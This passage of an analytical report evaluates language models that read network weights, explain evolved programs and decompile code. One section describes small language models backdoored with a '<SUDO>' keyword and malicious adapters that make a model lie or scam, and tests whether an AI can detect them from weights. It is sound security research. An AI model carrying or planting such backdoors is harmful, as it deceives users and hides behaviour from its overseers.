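For example, Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognizes handwritten digits, again in one reply and without seeing any images. It designed detectors for strokes, loops and bars and combined them into several drawn versions of each digit. Its networks averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of every digit gives 82.0%, and a trained network of the same size reaches 96.7%. Astra's rules clearly capture something about the shapes of digits, but only part of what the trained network learned from 60,000 examples, so a reader of the trained network would have to describe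 the rest.

Networks can be trained to be easier to read. *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes language models trained so that only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. The circuits in these models (the connected parts that produce a particular behaviour) are roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models, and the researchers could trace them down to single connections. This suggests that networks are hard to read largely because they have so many connections. The method helps only people who can choose how the network is trained.

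Neurons in ordinary networks may also be more specialized than most researchers assumed. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, claims that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative outputs count separately. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but partly overstated, and warns against comparing the 90% directly with an earlier figure of 1.7%. Even if the claim is right, a reader still has to find out what each neuron's main job is and how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer.

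### Finding a poisoned model

The most valuable use of weight reading would be to find hidden behaviour in a model before anyone runs it. Goworek and colleagues tested this with small language models of 190 million weights. They trained one to produce gibberish whenever its input contains the keyword `<SUDO>`. They then gave Astra the weight files of this model and a clean one, told it that one was poisoned, and asked which. Astra could open the files but not run code.

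One version mixed the poisoned examples in throughout training, while another used them only in extra training at the end. Other tests used adapters, which are small sets of added weights that change how an existing model behaves. Two harmless adapters made a model talk as if to a child or sound depressed, and two malicious ones made it lie or run a scam. In the hardest test, the malicious adapter had a backdoor that made the model misbehave only after a keyword.

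| Astra had to pick out | Correct | Chance of doing at least this well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| The model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| The model poisoned at the end | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| The malicious adapter | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| The adapter with a backdoor, high reasoning effort | 13 of 32 | 89% |
| The adapter with a backdoor, extra-high effort | 17 of 32 | 43% |

The last column treats each run as an independent coin toss, which favors Astra. All ten runs in the first row appear to concern the same two models. If Astra had relied on the same irrelevant difference between them every time, it would have been right either ten times or never. The adapters have the same problem, since two harmless and two malicious ones make only four pairs. Results from many separately trained models would be more convincing.

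For the first row, there is at least a good explanation of what Astra noticed. Language models store a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token they can read. Some tokens are reserved and hardly ever occur in text. In the clean model, the embeddings of these tokens still looked like the random starting values. In the poisoned model, training had changed them, because the gibberish was drawn from the whole vocabulary, including the reserved tokens.

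Like the dark cells in the game networks, this clue let Astra see which inputs had occurred during training. It depends on this particular attack, though, because a poisoned model that responded to its keyword with ordinary words would not leave such a clue.

Astra also misinterpreted the clue, taking the reserved tokens to be the trigger (the input that sets off the bad behaviour) when they were part of the output. Someone who acted on its explanation would have blocked the reserved tokens and left the real keyword working. Astra picked the right model in all ten runs but never identified the trigger.

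Astra's explanation for the model poisoned at the end was wrong too. That model is the clean one plus a little extra training, so the two differ by small changes spread over all the weights. Astra often called them related versions but could rarely tell which came later. It mostly pointed to the weights for the end-of-text token and concluded that the poisoned model had learned to stop early, when it had actually learned to write gibberish.

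In the malicious adapters, Astra located the largest changes, but it never identified that one adapter makes the model lie and the other makes it run scams. In the 64 runs with backdoors, it found neither the keyword nor the behaviour.

Picking out a poisoned model is much easier than explaining the poisoning. A reader can pick the right model by noticing any difference that correlates with poisoning, but explaining the poisoning requires tracing that difference through the network to a particular input and output. Picking the right model is therefore no evidence that the reader's explanation is correct.

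Even the choice was easier than it would be in practice, because Astra knew that exactly one of the two models was bad. A real auditor usually doesn't know whether anything is wrong and may have no clean version to compare with. The tests also didn't measure how often Astra would raise a false alarm when given two clean models, which matters a lot if most models are harmless.

A more realistic use would be to have a model suggest what looks suspicious and then run the network to check. For the poisoned model, feeding in the reserved tokens would show that nothing unusual happens, which would at least disprove Astra's explanation. Goworek and colleagues mention Fatih Bulut's recent reports of similar audits that succeeded, but those audits either examined much smaller networks or used Python.

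### Familiar methods or a new ability

None of the critics denies that Astra can do these tasks. They mostly dispute the suggestion that it understands weights directly, in a way that people can't. Goedecke argues that it repaired Qwen by taking the steps a human researcher would have. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, described its work as "old school mechanistic interpretability research rather than anything spooky". Mechanistic interpretability means working out from a network's parts how it computes its answers.

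One detail from the MIT post supports them. While analysing small language models, Astra multiplied certain weight matrices together to find the attention heads that copy earlier text, a published method that the researchers had never mentioned to it. Fazl Barez of Oxford University told the Hindustan Times that Astra probably has this ability only because its training included earlier experiments by people.

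This interpretation is less exciting, but it's useful to anyone who wants to rely on such explanations. If Astra uses known methods, a person can repeat its steps with a few lines of code, as Goedecke did with the heatmap. Astra will also probably fail on networks that those methods can't explain. A model doesn't have to be better than an expert to help. Goworek and colleagues point out that much of the work of inspecting a network, such as going through the features of a sparse autoencoder, is repetitive.

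Their own results are preliminary. They did the work in three days, and most results come from one to five runs per model and task. Opus 5.5 and Astra, the two main models under test, wrote most of the code for the experiments, and nobody outside the team has reviewed it. All the networks were small, and handwritten digits were the only task without clear rules. The MIT networks and logs are now public, so later models' training data may include them. Anyone who repeats the naming test on a newer model should train new networks for it, preferably on games that don't exist anywhere else.

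## Choosing the explaining model: size, generation and effort

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 named the right game every time they read the four trained networks. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 networks when Goworek and colleagues tested it. The newer models may be bigger, but they may also differ in other ways, so size may not explain the improvement.

A newer model may have more parameters, newer training data and more training after the initial phase of learning to predict text. It may also reason for longer before answering, and in some experiments it has tools, such as a compiler. OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose the sizes of their models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from size.

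### Why a raw score can mislead

If the 20 networks were evenly split among the four games, Opus 4.5 would have been right about a quarter of the time just by answering "Freeway". On the Freeway network alone, it would have looked like an excellent reader. The shuffled control exposes this kind of guessing. These are the results for three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download:

| Model | Correct with real weights | Correct with shuffled weights | Difference |
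|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 6 of 12 (50%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | 33 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11 of 28 (39%) | 4 of 14 (29%) | 11 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50 of 132 (38%) | 17 of 116 (15%) | 23 points |

DeepSeek and Qwen have almost the same raw score, but only Qwen clearly used the weights. Chance would almost never produce a gap like Qwen's over so many runs, but it could easily produce DeepSeek's. The two tests were not identical, because DeepSeek's results also include the networks that draw shapes. Kimi-K3 has the largest gap, but with only 12 runs on each side, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

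Qwen's answers also varied a lot from run to run. In 33 runs per game, it named Breakout correctly 15 times, Pac-Man 14, Freeway 12 and Pong 9, or 38% of the time overall. Its most common answer was right for Breakout, Pac-Man and, narrowly, Freeway (12 runs against 11 for the most common wrong answer), but wrong for Pong (9 against 10). Willison's report that Qwen3.8-27B, running on his laptop, could name the games is consistent with these results, because a model that is right 38% of the time will often be right in a single demonstration.

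The control matters less when scores are very high. Opus 5, from July 2026, got 28 of 29 networks right, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro named the game in 11 of 12 runs, which a model guessing among four games would practically never do. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's one mistake was to take Pac-Man for Sokoban, another game set in a maze. Its results on the shapes are harder to interpret. It identified the circle network in all three runs, the triangle network in one and the square network in none, which is much the same pattern as a model that usually answers "circle" would produce.

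### Newer or bigger

Kimi went from 6 to 11 correct answers in one generation, and Anthropic's models went from mostly guessing to almost perfect in less than a year. Goworek and colleagues looked at tokenizers, which split text into tokens, to find out whether further training could explain such improvements. Further training usually leaves a model's tokenizer unchanged, while a new base model (the result of the first phase of training) often comes with a new one.

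On the same twelve short texts, token counts were identical across GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, and also across Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. So neither company changed its tokenizer while OpenAI's models got better at reading weights and both companies' models got better at writing them. This suggests that further training contributed more to these gains than a bigger base model did. The evidence is weak, though, because a company can train a new, larger base model with its old tokenizer. It also doesn't cover the improvement in reading between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.

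Goworek and colleagues suspect that practice on long coding tasks helped, since it rewards a model for breaking a problem into parts and combining the solutions. The newer models may also have read more research on how neural networks work. Both ideas are plausible but untested.

The open-weight models generally did worse than Astra and Opus 5.5, by an amount that depended on the task. Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion weights, was also tested on finding poisoned or malicious models. Some of its runs reached the 300-turn limit without an answer, and the last column counts those as wrong.

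| Task | Astra | Qwen, finished runs | Qwen, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 23 of 32 (72%) |
| Find the model poisoned at the end | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 (38%) | 8 of 32 (25%) |
| Find the malicious adapter | 23 of 32 (72%) | 14 of 32 (44%) | 14 of 32 (44%) |

Qwen did surprisingly well on the easiest task, where guessing would give 50%, but no better than guessing on the other two. Like Astra, it could not reliably pick out the adapter with a backdoor, and it never found a trigger or described the bad behaviour. Qwen was also much weaker than Astra on the newly designed games. It found the three-by-three grid of holes in 3 of 10 runs, while Astra found it in 3 of 3.

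A small model can therefore be worth trying when the clue is obvious, but success there is weak evidence that it can handle harder cases. An open model also makes a test easier to repeat, because a downloaded copy stays the same, while a company can change or withdraw a closed model.

### Changing only the size

OpenAI's 2023 neuron study, an early test of different explainers, reported that the average simulation score rose with the explainer's capability, but that even GPT-4 explained neurons worse than people did. The researchers varied the size of the explainer and of the simulator in separate experiments. This matters because a better simulator could raise the score without any improvement in the explanations. A more capable model may also have had better training, so capability is not the same as size.

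Kohli and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with two models from one family, Gemma 4, with 12 and 31 billion weights. Both got the same prompts for recovering 50 C functions, each compiled with and without optimization, so the figures below are out of 100. "Callable but wrong" functions ran but failed the tests.

| Input | Correct, 12B | Correct, 31B | Callable but wrong, 12B | Callable but wrong, 31B |
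|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes in hexadecimal | 0 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| Ghidra's p-code | 3 | 8 | 22 | 27 |
| Assembly | 9 | 25 | 24 | 22 |
| Pseudo-C | 37 | 47 | 12 | 9 |

(The text of the paper describes the improvement on pseudo-C as 37%, but going from 37 to 47 is an increase of 27%.)

The 31B model recovered more functions than the 12B model from every kind of input, but the kind of input made a bigger difference than model size. The 12B model recovered 37 functions from pseudo-C, while the 31B model recovered 25 from assembly, so a small model with a good decompiler would be a better choice than the larger model with raw assembly.

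Memorization may also explain part of the performance gap between larger and smaller models. The functions come from a public collection that is older than all the models, and a larger model can memorize more of its training data. Functions written after the models were trained would be a fairer test.

### Fewer mistakes or more convincing ones

Compared with the smaller Gemma model, the larger one produced fewer functions that ran but were wrong when it was given pseudo-C, and more when it was given bytes or p-code. Those increases are only five functions each, so they could be due to chance. The larger model was better at producing a function that compiles and has the right inputs and outputs, even when it had not worked out what the function does, so more of its wrong answers on bytes and p-code looked finished. A larger share of its callable functions was still correct, whichever form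 of code it was given.

The readability score on pseudo-C barely differed between the 12B Gemma (about 0.41) and the 31B Gemma (about 0.40). Qwen3.8-27B scored higher (0.46) and produced more callable functions than the 31B Gemma (60 against 56), but fewer correct ones (43 against 47). About 28% of Qwen's callable functions were wrong, compared with 16% of Gemma's. With so few functions, this may not be a real difference between the models, but it is a good reason not to choose an explainer by how clean its output looks.

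*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* tests another pair from one family, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. The researchers measured a model's confidence by the average probability it gave to its own tokens, and compared its confidence in wrong answers under uninformative and misleading names. They could make this comparison for 49 of 50 functions with the smaller model but only 22 with the larger one, which suggests that the larger model made fewer mistakes. Misleading names raised the confidence of wrong answers for 30 of the 49 functions (61%) with the smaller model and 14 of the 22 (64%) with the larger one.

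The larger model was therefore wrong less often, but there is no sign that its confidence was a better warning of its errors. Neither percentage is far enough from 50% to rule out chance. Two models trained specially for code, each with about 7 billion weights, mostly became less confident in their wrong answers when the names were misleading. Training may affect this change in confidence more than size does.

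Neither study asked people to read prose explanations from small and large models, so a larger model's false explanations may still mislead readers more because they contain more correct detail, as Opus 5.5's account of the satellite-image classifier did.

### Training, prompts and tools

Across model families, size was a poor guide to how well a model predicted a short program's output. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the seven models in the obfuscation study, using the original code. The average covers 21 prompts. The last two columns give results for a prompt that simply asked for the output and one that asked for a line-by-line simulation and included a worked example.

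| Model | Billions of weights | Reasoning model | Average | Plain prompt | Simulation with example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | Yes | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 3 | Yes | 45 | 25 | 55 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 4 | Yes | 6 | 0 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 6.7 | No | 9 | 0 | 20 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 7 | No | 12 | 30 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 | Yes | 64 | 70 | 65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | No | 16 | 5 | 40 |

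The largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 16%, while a reasoning model less than half its size averaged 45%. The researchers conclude that the reasoning models improve with size, except for Phi-4 Mini. But four models from different families are too few to show this, and Phi-4 Mini matched the best model once it got a suitable prompt. Its low average seems to come largely from how the researchers asked. (Each figure in the last two columns is based on 20 questions, so a single question changes it by five points.)

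The strongest reasoning models also needed enough tokens to reason. Their accuracy collapsed under tight token limits, the strictest of which was 50 tokens, with an odds ratio of 12.5. A drop of that size would take a model from 60% correct to about 11%. A user who caps answer length to save money may therefore get bad explanations from a model that would otherwise explain well.

More reasoning does not always help, however. Even at extra-high effort, Astra did not do clearly better than guessing on the backdoored adapter. When writing a network, Opus 5.5 sometimes reasoned for so long that it ran out of output tokens before giving any weights. This happened in 5 of 9 runs at the setting used in the original experiment. Effort settings also differ between companies, so running two companies' models on "high" is not a controlled comparison.

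The procedure around the model can make more difference than the model's size, generation or effort. Kohli and colleagues compared DeGPT, FidelityGPT and Agent4Decompile, all running on Gemma 4 31B, and found pass rates from 25% to 58%. Giving the model one round of compiler errors added 12 correct functions out of 100, slightly more than the 10 added by going from 12 to 31 billion weights.

Special training can also help, but only with the kind of artifact it covers. The version of LLM4Decompile that reads assembly was trained on code for one type of processor, x86-64. It recovered 22% of the functions for that processor and 0% to 5% for the other eight types.

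General models also differ in which artifacts they handle best, so the model that comes first in a test on C may be the wrong choice for something else. Without compiler feedback, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B did about equally well on C functions. But Gemma recovered 7% of the Go functions and Qwen none, while Qwen did slightly better on Fortran (13% against 9%).

### How a strong rebuilder hides a weak explainer

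When one model both explains an artifact and rebuilds it, a larger version may score higher only because it is a better rebuilder.

The Breakout experiments show how much a rebuilder could contribute. Goworek and colleagues also asked models to write a Python program that plays Breakout, given the rules but no network to copy. Opus 5's program scored 580, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's programs averaged 439 and Qwen3.8-27B's averaged 129, compared with 502.9 for Astra's network.

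Suppose an explainer reads Astra's network and reports only that it plays Breakout. If the rebuilder is Opus 5 and has the rules, it could write a program that scores higher than the network. The explanation would then seem complete if judged by game score, even though it omits how the network chooses its moves. With Qwen as the rebuilder, the same explanation would probably seem poor. Comparing the program's moves with the network's in each game state would be a much stricter test, since two good players can often make different moves.

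A strong rebuilder can also make good and bad explainers look alike. If it already passes 85% of the tests with no explanation, even a perfect explanation can add only 15 percentage points. A weak rebuilder may fail to follow a correct explanation that is long or detailed. The solution is to use the same rebuilder for every explainer, then repeat the comparison with a different one. If the explainers' ranking changes, the test depends too much on the rebuilder.

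A model's skill at building is also a poor guide to its skill at explaining. GPT-5.6 Sol could not write a network that plays Breakout well, but it translated Astra's network into Python that matched it in every game state tested. Tests of explaining models should therefore measure their explanations directly.

### A size comparison that a reader could run

Such a test needs one family of open-weight models in at least three sizes from the same generation. Two sizes can show a difference, but a third helps to show whether the improvement continues or levels off. It could work like this:

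1. Write about 50 short functions that have never been online, each with an arbitrary detail, such as skipping numbers that end in 7. Replace the names with numbered placeholders.
2. Ask every size for three explanations of each function, with the same prompt, the same length limit, the same token allowance for reasoning and no tools.
3. Give each explanation to one fixed rebuilder from a different family, and run its program and the original on the same inputs, including empty lists and negative numbers.
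4. Repeat the rebuild with no explanation, and again with an explanation of a different function.

As in the round-trip check, the lift for each model size is the score with an explanation minus the score without one. The score without an explanation is the same for every size, so subtracting it doesn't change the ranking. The mismatched explanations serve as the shuffled control. If they score nearly as well as the real ones, the rebuilder is mostly not using the content of the explanations.

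The two model sizes should be compared function by function, using the average score of the three explanations. If the two sizes differ on 20 functions and the larger model wins on 15 of them, the chance of it doing at least that well by luck is about 2%. If it wins on 12, the chance is about 25%, and the test needs more functions. It also helps to count the rebuilt programs that run but give wrong results, and to check whether the explanations behind them contain the same mistakes.

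Once the effect of size is clear, the smallest model can be tested again on the same functions, with a larger reasoning allowance or with access to a compiler. If either closes most of the gap with the larger models, the small model is probably the better choice, and the money saved can pay for more explanations and more checks of each one.

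## Explaining evolved programs so that people learn from them

A rebuild score shows whether another model can use an explanation. People often want to understand an evolved program themselves, because it may contain an idea they could apply in their own work. Several systems now produce explanations for this purpose, but few of their developers have measured whether anyone learned from the explanations.

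### Chatbots and reports for evolved formulas

The chatbot that explained the wine formula belongs to GP4NLDR, a web tool by Maddigan and colleagues. A user can evolve formulas that reduce a dataset to a few numbers per item and then ask questions about them. Before the first question, the tool sends GPT-3.5 the formulas, the meaning of each operator, the names of the inputs and the settings of the run. It also sends a standard classifier's accuracy with all the original measurements and its accuracy with only the new numbers. The tool then prompts the model for "an exciting summary of the results" in about 80 words.

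To reduce invented answers, Maddigan and colleagues added retrieval, in which software looks up relevant passages in research papers on the method and puts them in the prompt. The lookup runs only if the question contains one of nine keywords, such as "gp-mal" or "umap". When they asked whether one scoring method was better than another, the chatbot replied that it had no information comparing the two. They write that retrieval and a detailed prompt generally solved the problem of invented answers, but they did not count those that remained. They also concede that no robust solution exists.

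They tested the chatbot in three case studies, writing the questions themselves and checking its answers against the formulas by hand. They left tests with other people to future work, so their claim that the tool greatly improves explainability depends on their own reading of a few conversations.

Some of those answers also required little understanding. The chatbot called the wine formulas, whose accuracy fell from 98% to 93%, an effective reduction, and the image formulas, whose accuracy fell from 99% to 64%, not very good. Both judgements are reasonable, but anyone could make them from the accuracy figures alone. The chatbot also listed the ten most important of the 1,024 pixels, having explained that importance depends on how a pixel appears in the formulas. The researchers checked the list by counting each pixel's appearances and noting how near the top of the formula they were. Changing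 one pixel at a time and measuring the effect on the output would have been a better check.

*EvoSpeak* (Xu, Liu and Ong, 2025) applies a similar idea to factory scheduling. Jobs arrive unpredictably, and each needs several steps on different machines. An evolved rule calculates scores that decide which job goes next and which machine it uses. ChatGPT 4.0 reads existing rules and writes new ones for the evolution to start from. Afterwards, it writes a report explaining the best evolved rule.

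Starting from ChatGPT's rules helped a little. In three of six tests with a single goal, the final rules were significantly better than those from ordinary genetic programming. In one of these tests, the average time a job spent in the factory fell from 571.0 to 564.8. But ChatGPT's rules also tended to be longer than random starting rules, which works against the system's aim of making evolved rules easier to understand.

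Xu and colleagues planned to assess the explanations for clarity, faithfulness to the rules and usefulness. They report no results of such an assessment and no user study. They do print one long sample report, about the existing rules that ChatGPT read before the evolution started. According to this report, one rule chooses machines "using slack and transport times". Slack is the time a job can still lose without missing its due date. With plain names for the inputs and one redundant step removed, the rule is:

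```
longest = max(transport, processing)
load    = max(processing, min(queued_work, max(queue_length, transport)))
rest    = transport + queued_work
          + min(longest, max(steps_left, transport + next_processing))
score   = longest × load × rest
```

The inputs measure transport and processing times, remaining steps and queues. The system has an input called `SLACK` and another for the due date, but this rule uses neither, so the explanation is false. A text search would have revealed the mistake. The sample report also omits whether the highest or the lowest score wins, so a reader couldn't use it to predict which machine gets the job.

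Another rule in the report contains `(- NIQ NIQ)`, which subtracts the number of waiting operations from itself, so it is always 0. If we judged a variable's importance by how often it appears, as in the pixel example, we would count this as two signs that `NIQ` matters.

### A packing rule that beats best-fit

Herrmann and Pallez analysed evolved heuristics without using a language model to explain them. The heuristics are for bin packing, which means fitting items of different sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, each item has to go into a bin as it arrives, before the later items are known. A common solution is best-fit, which puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it.

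FunSearch evolved c12, the heuristic with eleven conditions discussed earlier, for bins that hold 150 units and items of 20 to 100 units. Suppose an item of 60 units arrives and two bins have 75 and 90 units free. Best-fit puts the item in the first bin and leaves 15 units, which are wasted because no item is that small. c12 puts it in the second and leaves 30 units, enough for a small item later. c12 will still leave a gap of up to 7 units, because that wastes little space.

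The code contains no hint of this reason. Herrmann and Pallez inferred it from the item sizes and present it as a hypothesis. In 1,000 random tests with 500 items each, c12 used 2.0% fewer bins than best-fit on average. With fewer than 90 items it did worse, probably because too few items arrived to fill the gaps it had left.

They then wrote a simpler rule with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

```
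if the item would leave at most a units in some bin:
    use the fullest such bin
otherwise, if it would leave at least b units in some bin:
    use the first such bin
otherwise:
    open a new bin
```

With a = 5 and b = 24, this rule used 2.71% fewer bins than best-fit and 0.71% fewer than c12. Finding good values takes a few minutes on a laptop, whereas FunSearch drew about a million samples from a language model. The simpler rule also did better on other ranges of item sizes, where the evolved heuristics often failed. But that comparison favours the simpler rule, because Herrmann and Pallez retuned a and b for each range and left the evolved heuristics unchanged.

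They also admit that knowing that a rule better than best-fit existed may have helped them find their own. Even a program that nobody understands can be useful, because it shows that an improvement is possible.

### Readable code that people cannot predict

Another FunSearch heuristic, c14, is much harder to understand. It is for bins of 100 units and mostly medium-sized items. If s is the size of the item, b the free space in a bin and c the capacity, it works like this:

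```
f           = (b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³
score       = f if the item fits exactly, otherwise −f
final score = score − score of the previous bin in the list
```

The item goes into the bin with the highest final score. (The first bin in the list has no previous bin and keeps its score.) Each line is simple arithmetic, but the last one makes a bin's score depend on its neighbour. For an item of 50 and three bins with 60, 80 and 100 units free, the calculation gives:

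| Free space, in list order | Scores | Final scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 80, 100 | −33.5, −10.6, −4.1 | −33.5, 22.9, 6.5 | The bin with 80 free |
| 80, 60, 100 | −10.6, −33.5, −4.1 | −10.6, −22.9, 29.4 | The empty bin |

For the same item and bins, changing the order of the bins changes the choice, and a real run has many more than three bins.

Herrmann and Pallez got as far as the last line by reading the code. They then ran c14 on 50,000 items and compared each decision with that of worst-fit, which chooses the emptiest bin already in use. When both put an item into a used bin, they mostly chose the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin when a used one still had room. Herrmann and Pallez plotted how much space the used bin would have had left in those cases and found the threshold mentioned earlier, which is not in the code. They give it as about 20 in one place and 21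 in another.

They summarize c14 as a rule with three cases. If the item fits a bin exactly, c14 puts it there. Otherwise, if the item would leave more than about 20 units in a used bin, c14 applies worst-fit. If neither holds, it opens a new bin. They note that this summary is only approximate. For the second row of the table, it wrongly predicts that the item goes into the bin with 80 units free.

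Herrmann and Pallez argue that being able to read the code made little difference in their experiments, which would have worked equally well on a program whose code was hidden. Their test of interpretability requires predictions to be efficient as well as correct. The efficiency requirement matters here because anyone with a calculator and enough time could predict what c14 will do.

They then apply a somewhat different test, asking whether a reader could have told from the code that a heuristic would beat best-fit. A program can fail this test even if its individual decisions are easy to predict. c12 comes close to failing this way, because its conditions are clear but its advantage depends on a fact about item sizes that isn't in the code. The two tests are better kept separate, since people can operate a program if they can predict its decisions, but to improve it they need to know why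 it works.

Their evidence is the experience of two specialists, who did not measure how well other readers could predict either heuristic. For c14, the case is still convincing because the specialists needed so much work to reach an approximate answer.

### The claim about discovered programs

The claim they were examining comes from *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), which introduced FunSearch and said that the programs it discovers "tend to be more interpretable than raw solutions". This is a modest standard, because the raw solution to a mathematical problem may be a list of hundreds of points. A reader can learn more from a program that generates the list than from the list itself, and still find the program hard to predict. The analysis of c14 therefore doesn't refute the claim, but it does show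 how weak the claim is.

The best evidence that people can learn from evolved programs comes from pure mathematics. A cap set is a collection of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three points in a line. FunSearch evolved a program that builds a cap set with 512 points in eight dimensions, more than anyone had found before. When Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the program, they noticed that it checks whether a point has the same value in mirrored positions, counting from the start and from the end. Simplifying the program let them write an explicit construction of the set by hand.

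They learned even more from a program for the related problem of combining small cap sets into large ones. The program treats its twelve coordinates as four groups of three, and the researchers found that the resulting set has a symmetry based on the same groups. They report that this discovery let them construct a much wider range of sets.

In both cases, people used what they had read to make something new, which is much better evidence that they understood it than a claim that the code is readable. But these readers were the researchers who had run the search, and no language model explained the programs to them. There has been no comparable success with bin packing so far. Herrmann and Pallez found 91 papers that cite the FunSearch paper and mention bin packing, but none that builds on the evolved heuristics themselves.

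### Explanations while programs evolve

Explanations could also help people guide a search before it ends. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for following and steering programs that a language model is evolving. It shows the programs as a tree, with their scores and the model's own description of each change. A chat assistant explains one program or compares two, and can attach notes to particular lines. Users can suggest a change, merge two programs or stop the model from making further versions of one.

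Twelve people with experience in algorithm design or optimization tried both EvoMaestro and the interface of an existing system, ShinkaEvolve. For each, they explored about 50 programs and had 15 minutes to identify the most promising ones, describe the main strategies and find programs that exploited weaknesses in the scoring. These are good tasks for measuring understanding, but Liang and colleagues report no scores for the answers. They report what participants thought:

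| Measure, on a scale from 1 to 7 | EvoMaestro | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability (average, higher is better) | 6.20 | 4.65 |
| Usability (average, higher is better) | 6.31 | 4.61 |
| Overall workload (median, lower is better) | 3.08 | 4.25 |
| Lack of success at the task, as participants saw it (median, lower is better) | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant. Participants clearly preferred EvoMaestro and found it less tiring, but they didn't feel they had done the tasks any better. Liang and colleagues conclude that EvoMaestro improves understanding, but these ratings aren't enough to support that conclusion. Three of the twelve participants had also taken part in the interviews that shaped the design.

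Participants rated the chat assistant higher than any other feature, giving it an average of 6.42 for helping them understand programs they would have found difficult alone. A participant who believed a false explanation would probably have rated the assistant highly too. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may be plausible but incorrect, and that experts may miss the errors, especially outside their own field.

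A separate demonstration better shows how someone could test their own understanding, by checking a belief about a program against its logs and then making a change that should help if the belief is right. One co-author spent about 16 hours over seven days evolving programs that route traffic in a computing cluster. He suspected that the best programs were stopping too early. He checked the logs of some of them and found that none ran for more than 20 of the 50 seconds allowed, so he told the model to continue searching until just before the limit. The score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. It eventually reached 45,800, but nobody ran the same search without him, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from his guidance.

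### Explanations that models preferred but people did not learn from

In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) measured people's learning directly. They used programs from a system that learns logical rules from examples instead of evolving them, but explaining the programs is much the same task. The rules describe how to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that most evenly divides the parts that could still be faulty.

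Two language models described the rules in plain English, and a third combined their descriptions into one explanation. To find out whether people learn from such an explanation, Ai and colleagues use a simple difference:

```
effect = average score after studying the explanation
         − average score after studying only examples
```

Each group has different people, who answer new questions and cannot look back at what they studied. In the trial, a third group read short explanations written by experts. Everyone then chose the best first test in 15 problems: five about circuits, five about blocked water pipes and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works for all three kinds, so the pipe and list problems show whether people could transfer it.

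A choice earned points according to how much it would reveal:

```
information = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)
```

Here p is the share of suspects in the smaller of the two groups the test separates. With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four provides 1 bit of information, and one that splits them one and seven provides 0.54. Ai and colleagues adjusted the scores so that the best available test always earned 1 point. This scoring is more informative than marking answers right or wrong, because someone who partly understands the strategy still earns points.

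The model-written explanations gave people no advantage over studying examples alone. The short expert explanations helped learners who had scored higher at the start. Ai and colleagues describe the results as exploratory. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might write better explanations.

More worryingly, three language models had rated the explanations highly, judging them better than hand-written templates from earlier studies, even though those templates had taught people successfully. For one task, the models also gave high scores to explanations that were wrong because they ignored the structure of the circuit. The researchers excluded these from the trial only because they checked the best-rated explanations by hand.

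The judges' instructions may be partly responsible, because they called for a clear and concise explanation but also rewarded depth, creativity and detail. Earlier experiments of this kind found that an explanation can do harm if following it takes more effort than solving the problem unaided. A model can read a long explanation easily, so it may not detect that a person would give up or lose track.

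### How to test whether people understand

The packing heuristic c12 is a convenient example for designing a better test. Suppose that people have read an explanation of it and know the bin capacity and the range of item sizes. They could then answer questions like these:

| Task | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Two bins have 75 and 90 units free. Which one gets an item of 60? | The one with 90 |
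| Modification | The smallest item is now 30 instead of 20. What should change? | Raise the limit of 21 to about 30, because smaller gaps are now useless |
| Transfer | Two rods of 150 and 170 cm are left, and no order is ever shorter than 40 cm. Many more orders will come. Which rod should supply an order for 125 cm? | The 170 cm rod, because the remaining 45 cm are still usable |

Someone who has memorized "at most 7 or more than 21" can answer the first question but probably not the second, which requires knowing why the rule works. A familiar rule should also give the wrong answer to the prediction question. If the bins had 65 and 90 units free, best-fit would give the same answer as c12, and a reader who had learned nothing could get it right.

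It makes sense to randomly assign people to the code alone, the code with the model's explanation, or the code with a short explanation by an expert, and to give everyone the same amount of time. The code-only group is essential because the students in the obfuscation study often failed to predict the output of even short, ordinary functions, so a low score may reflect the difficulty of the task rather than a bad explanation. Recording how long people take also matters, because a prediction that needs an hour of arithmetic is inefficient.

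Researchers could also give some readers an explanation with one deliberate mistake, while still letting them see and run the code. If readers repeat the mistake in their answers, the explanation has persuaded them without helping them check it. Many of the students who saw misleading names in the NomNom study made this kind of error. Researchers should tell participants about the mistake afterwards.

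Such a test needs more people than a survey of opinions. If each person answers one question, reliably detecting an improvement from 60% to 80% correct takes about 80 people per group. Asking each person several questions reduces that number, but twelve participants would still be too few to detect anything except a large effect. Ratings can still show whether an explanation is tedious or a screen is confusing.

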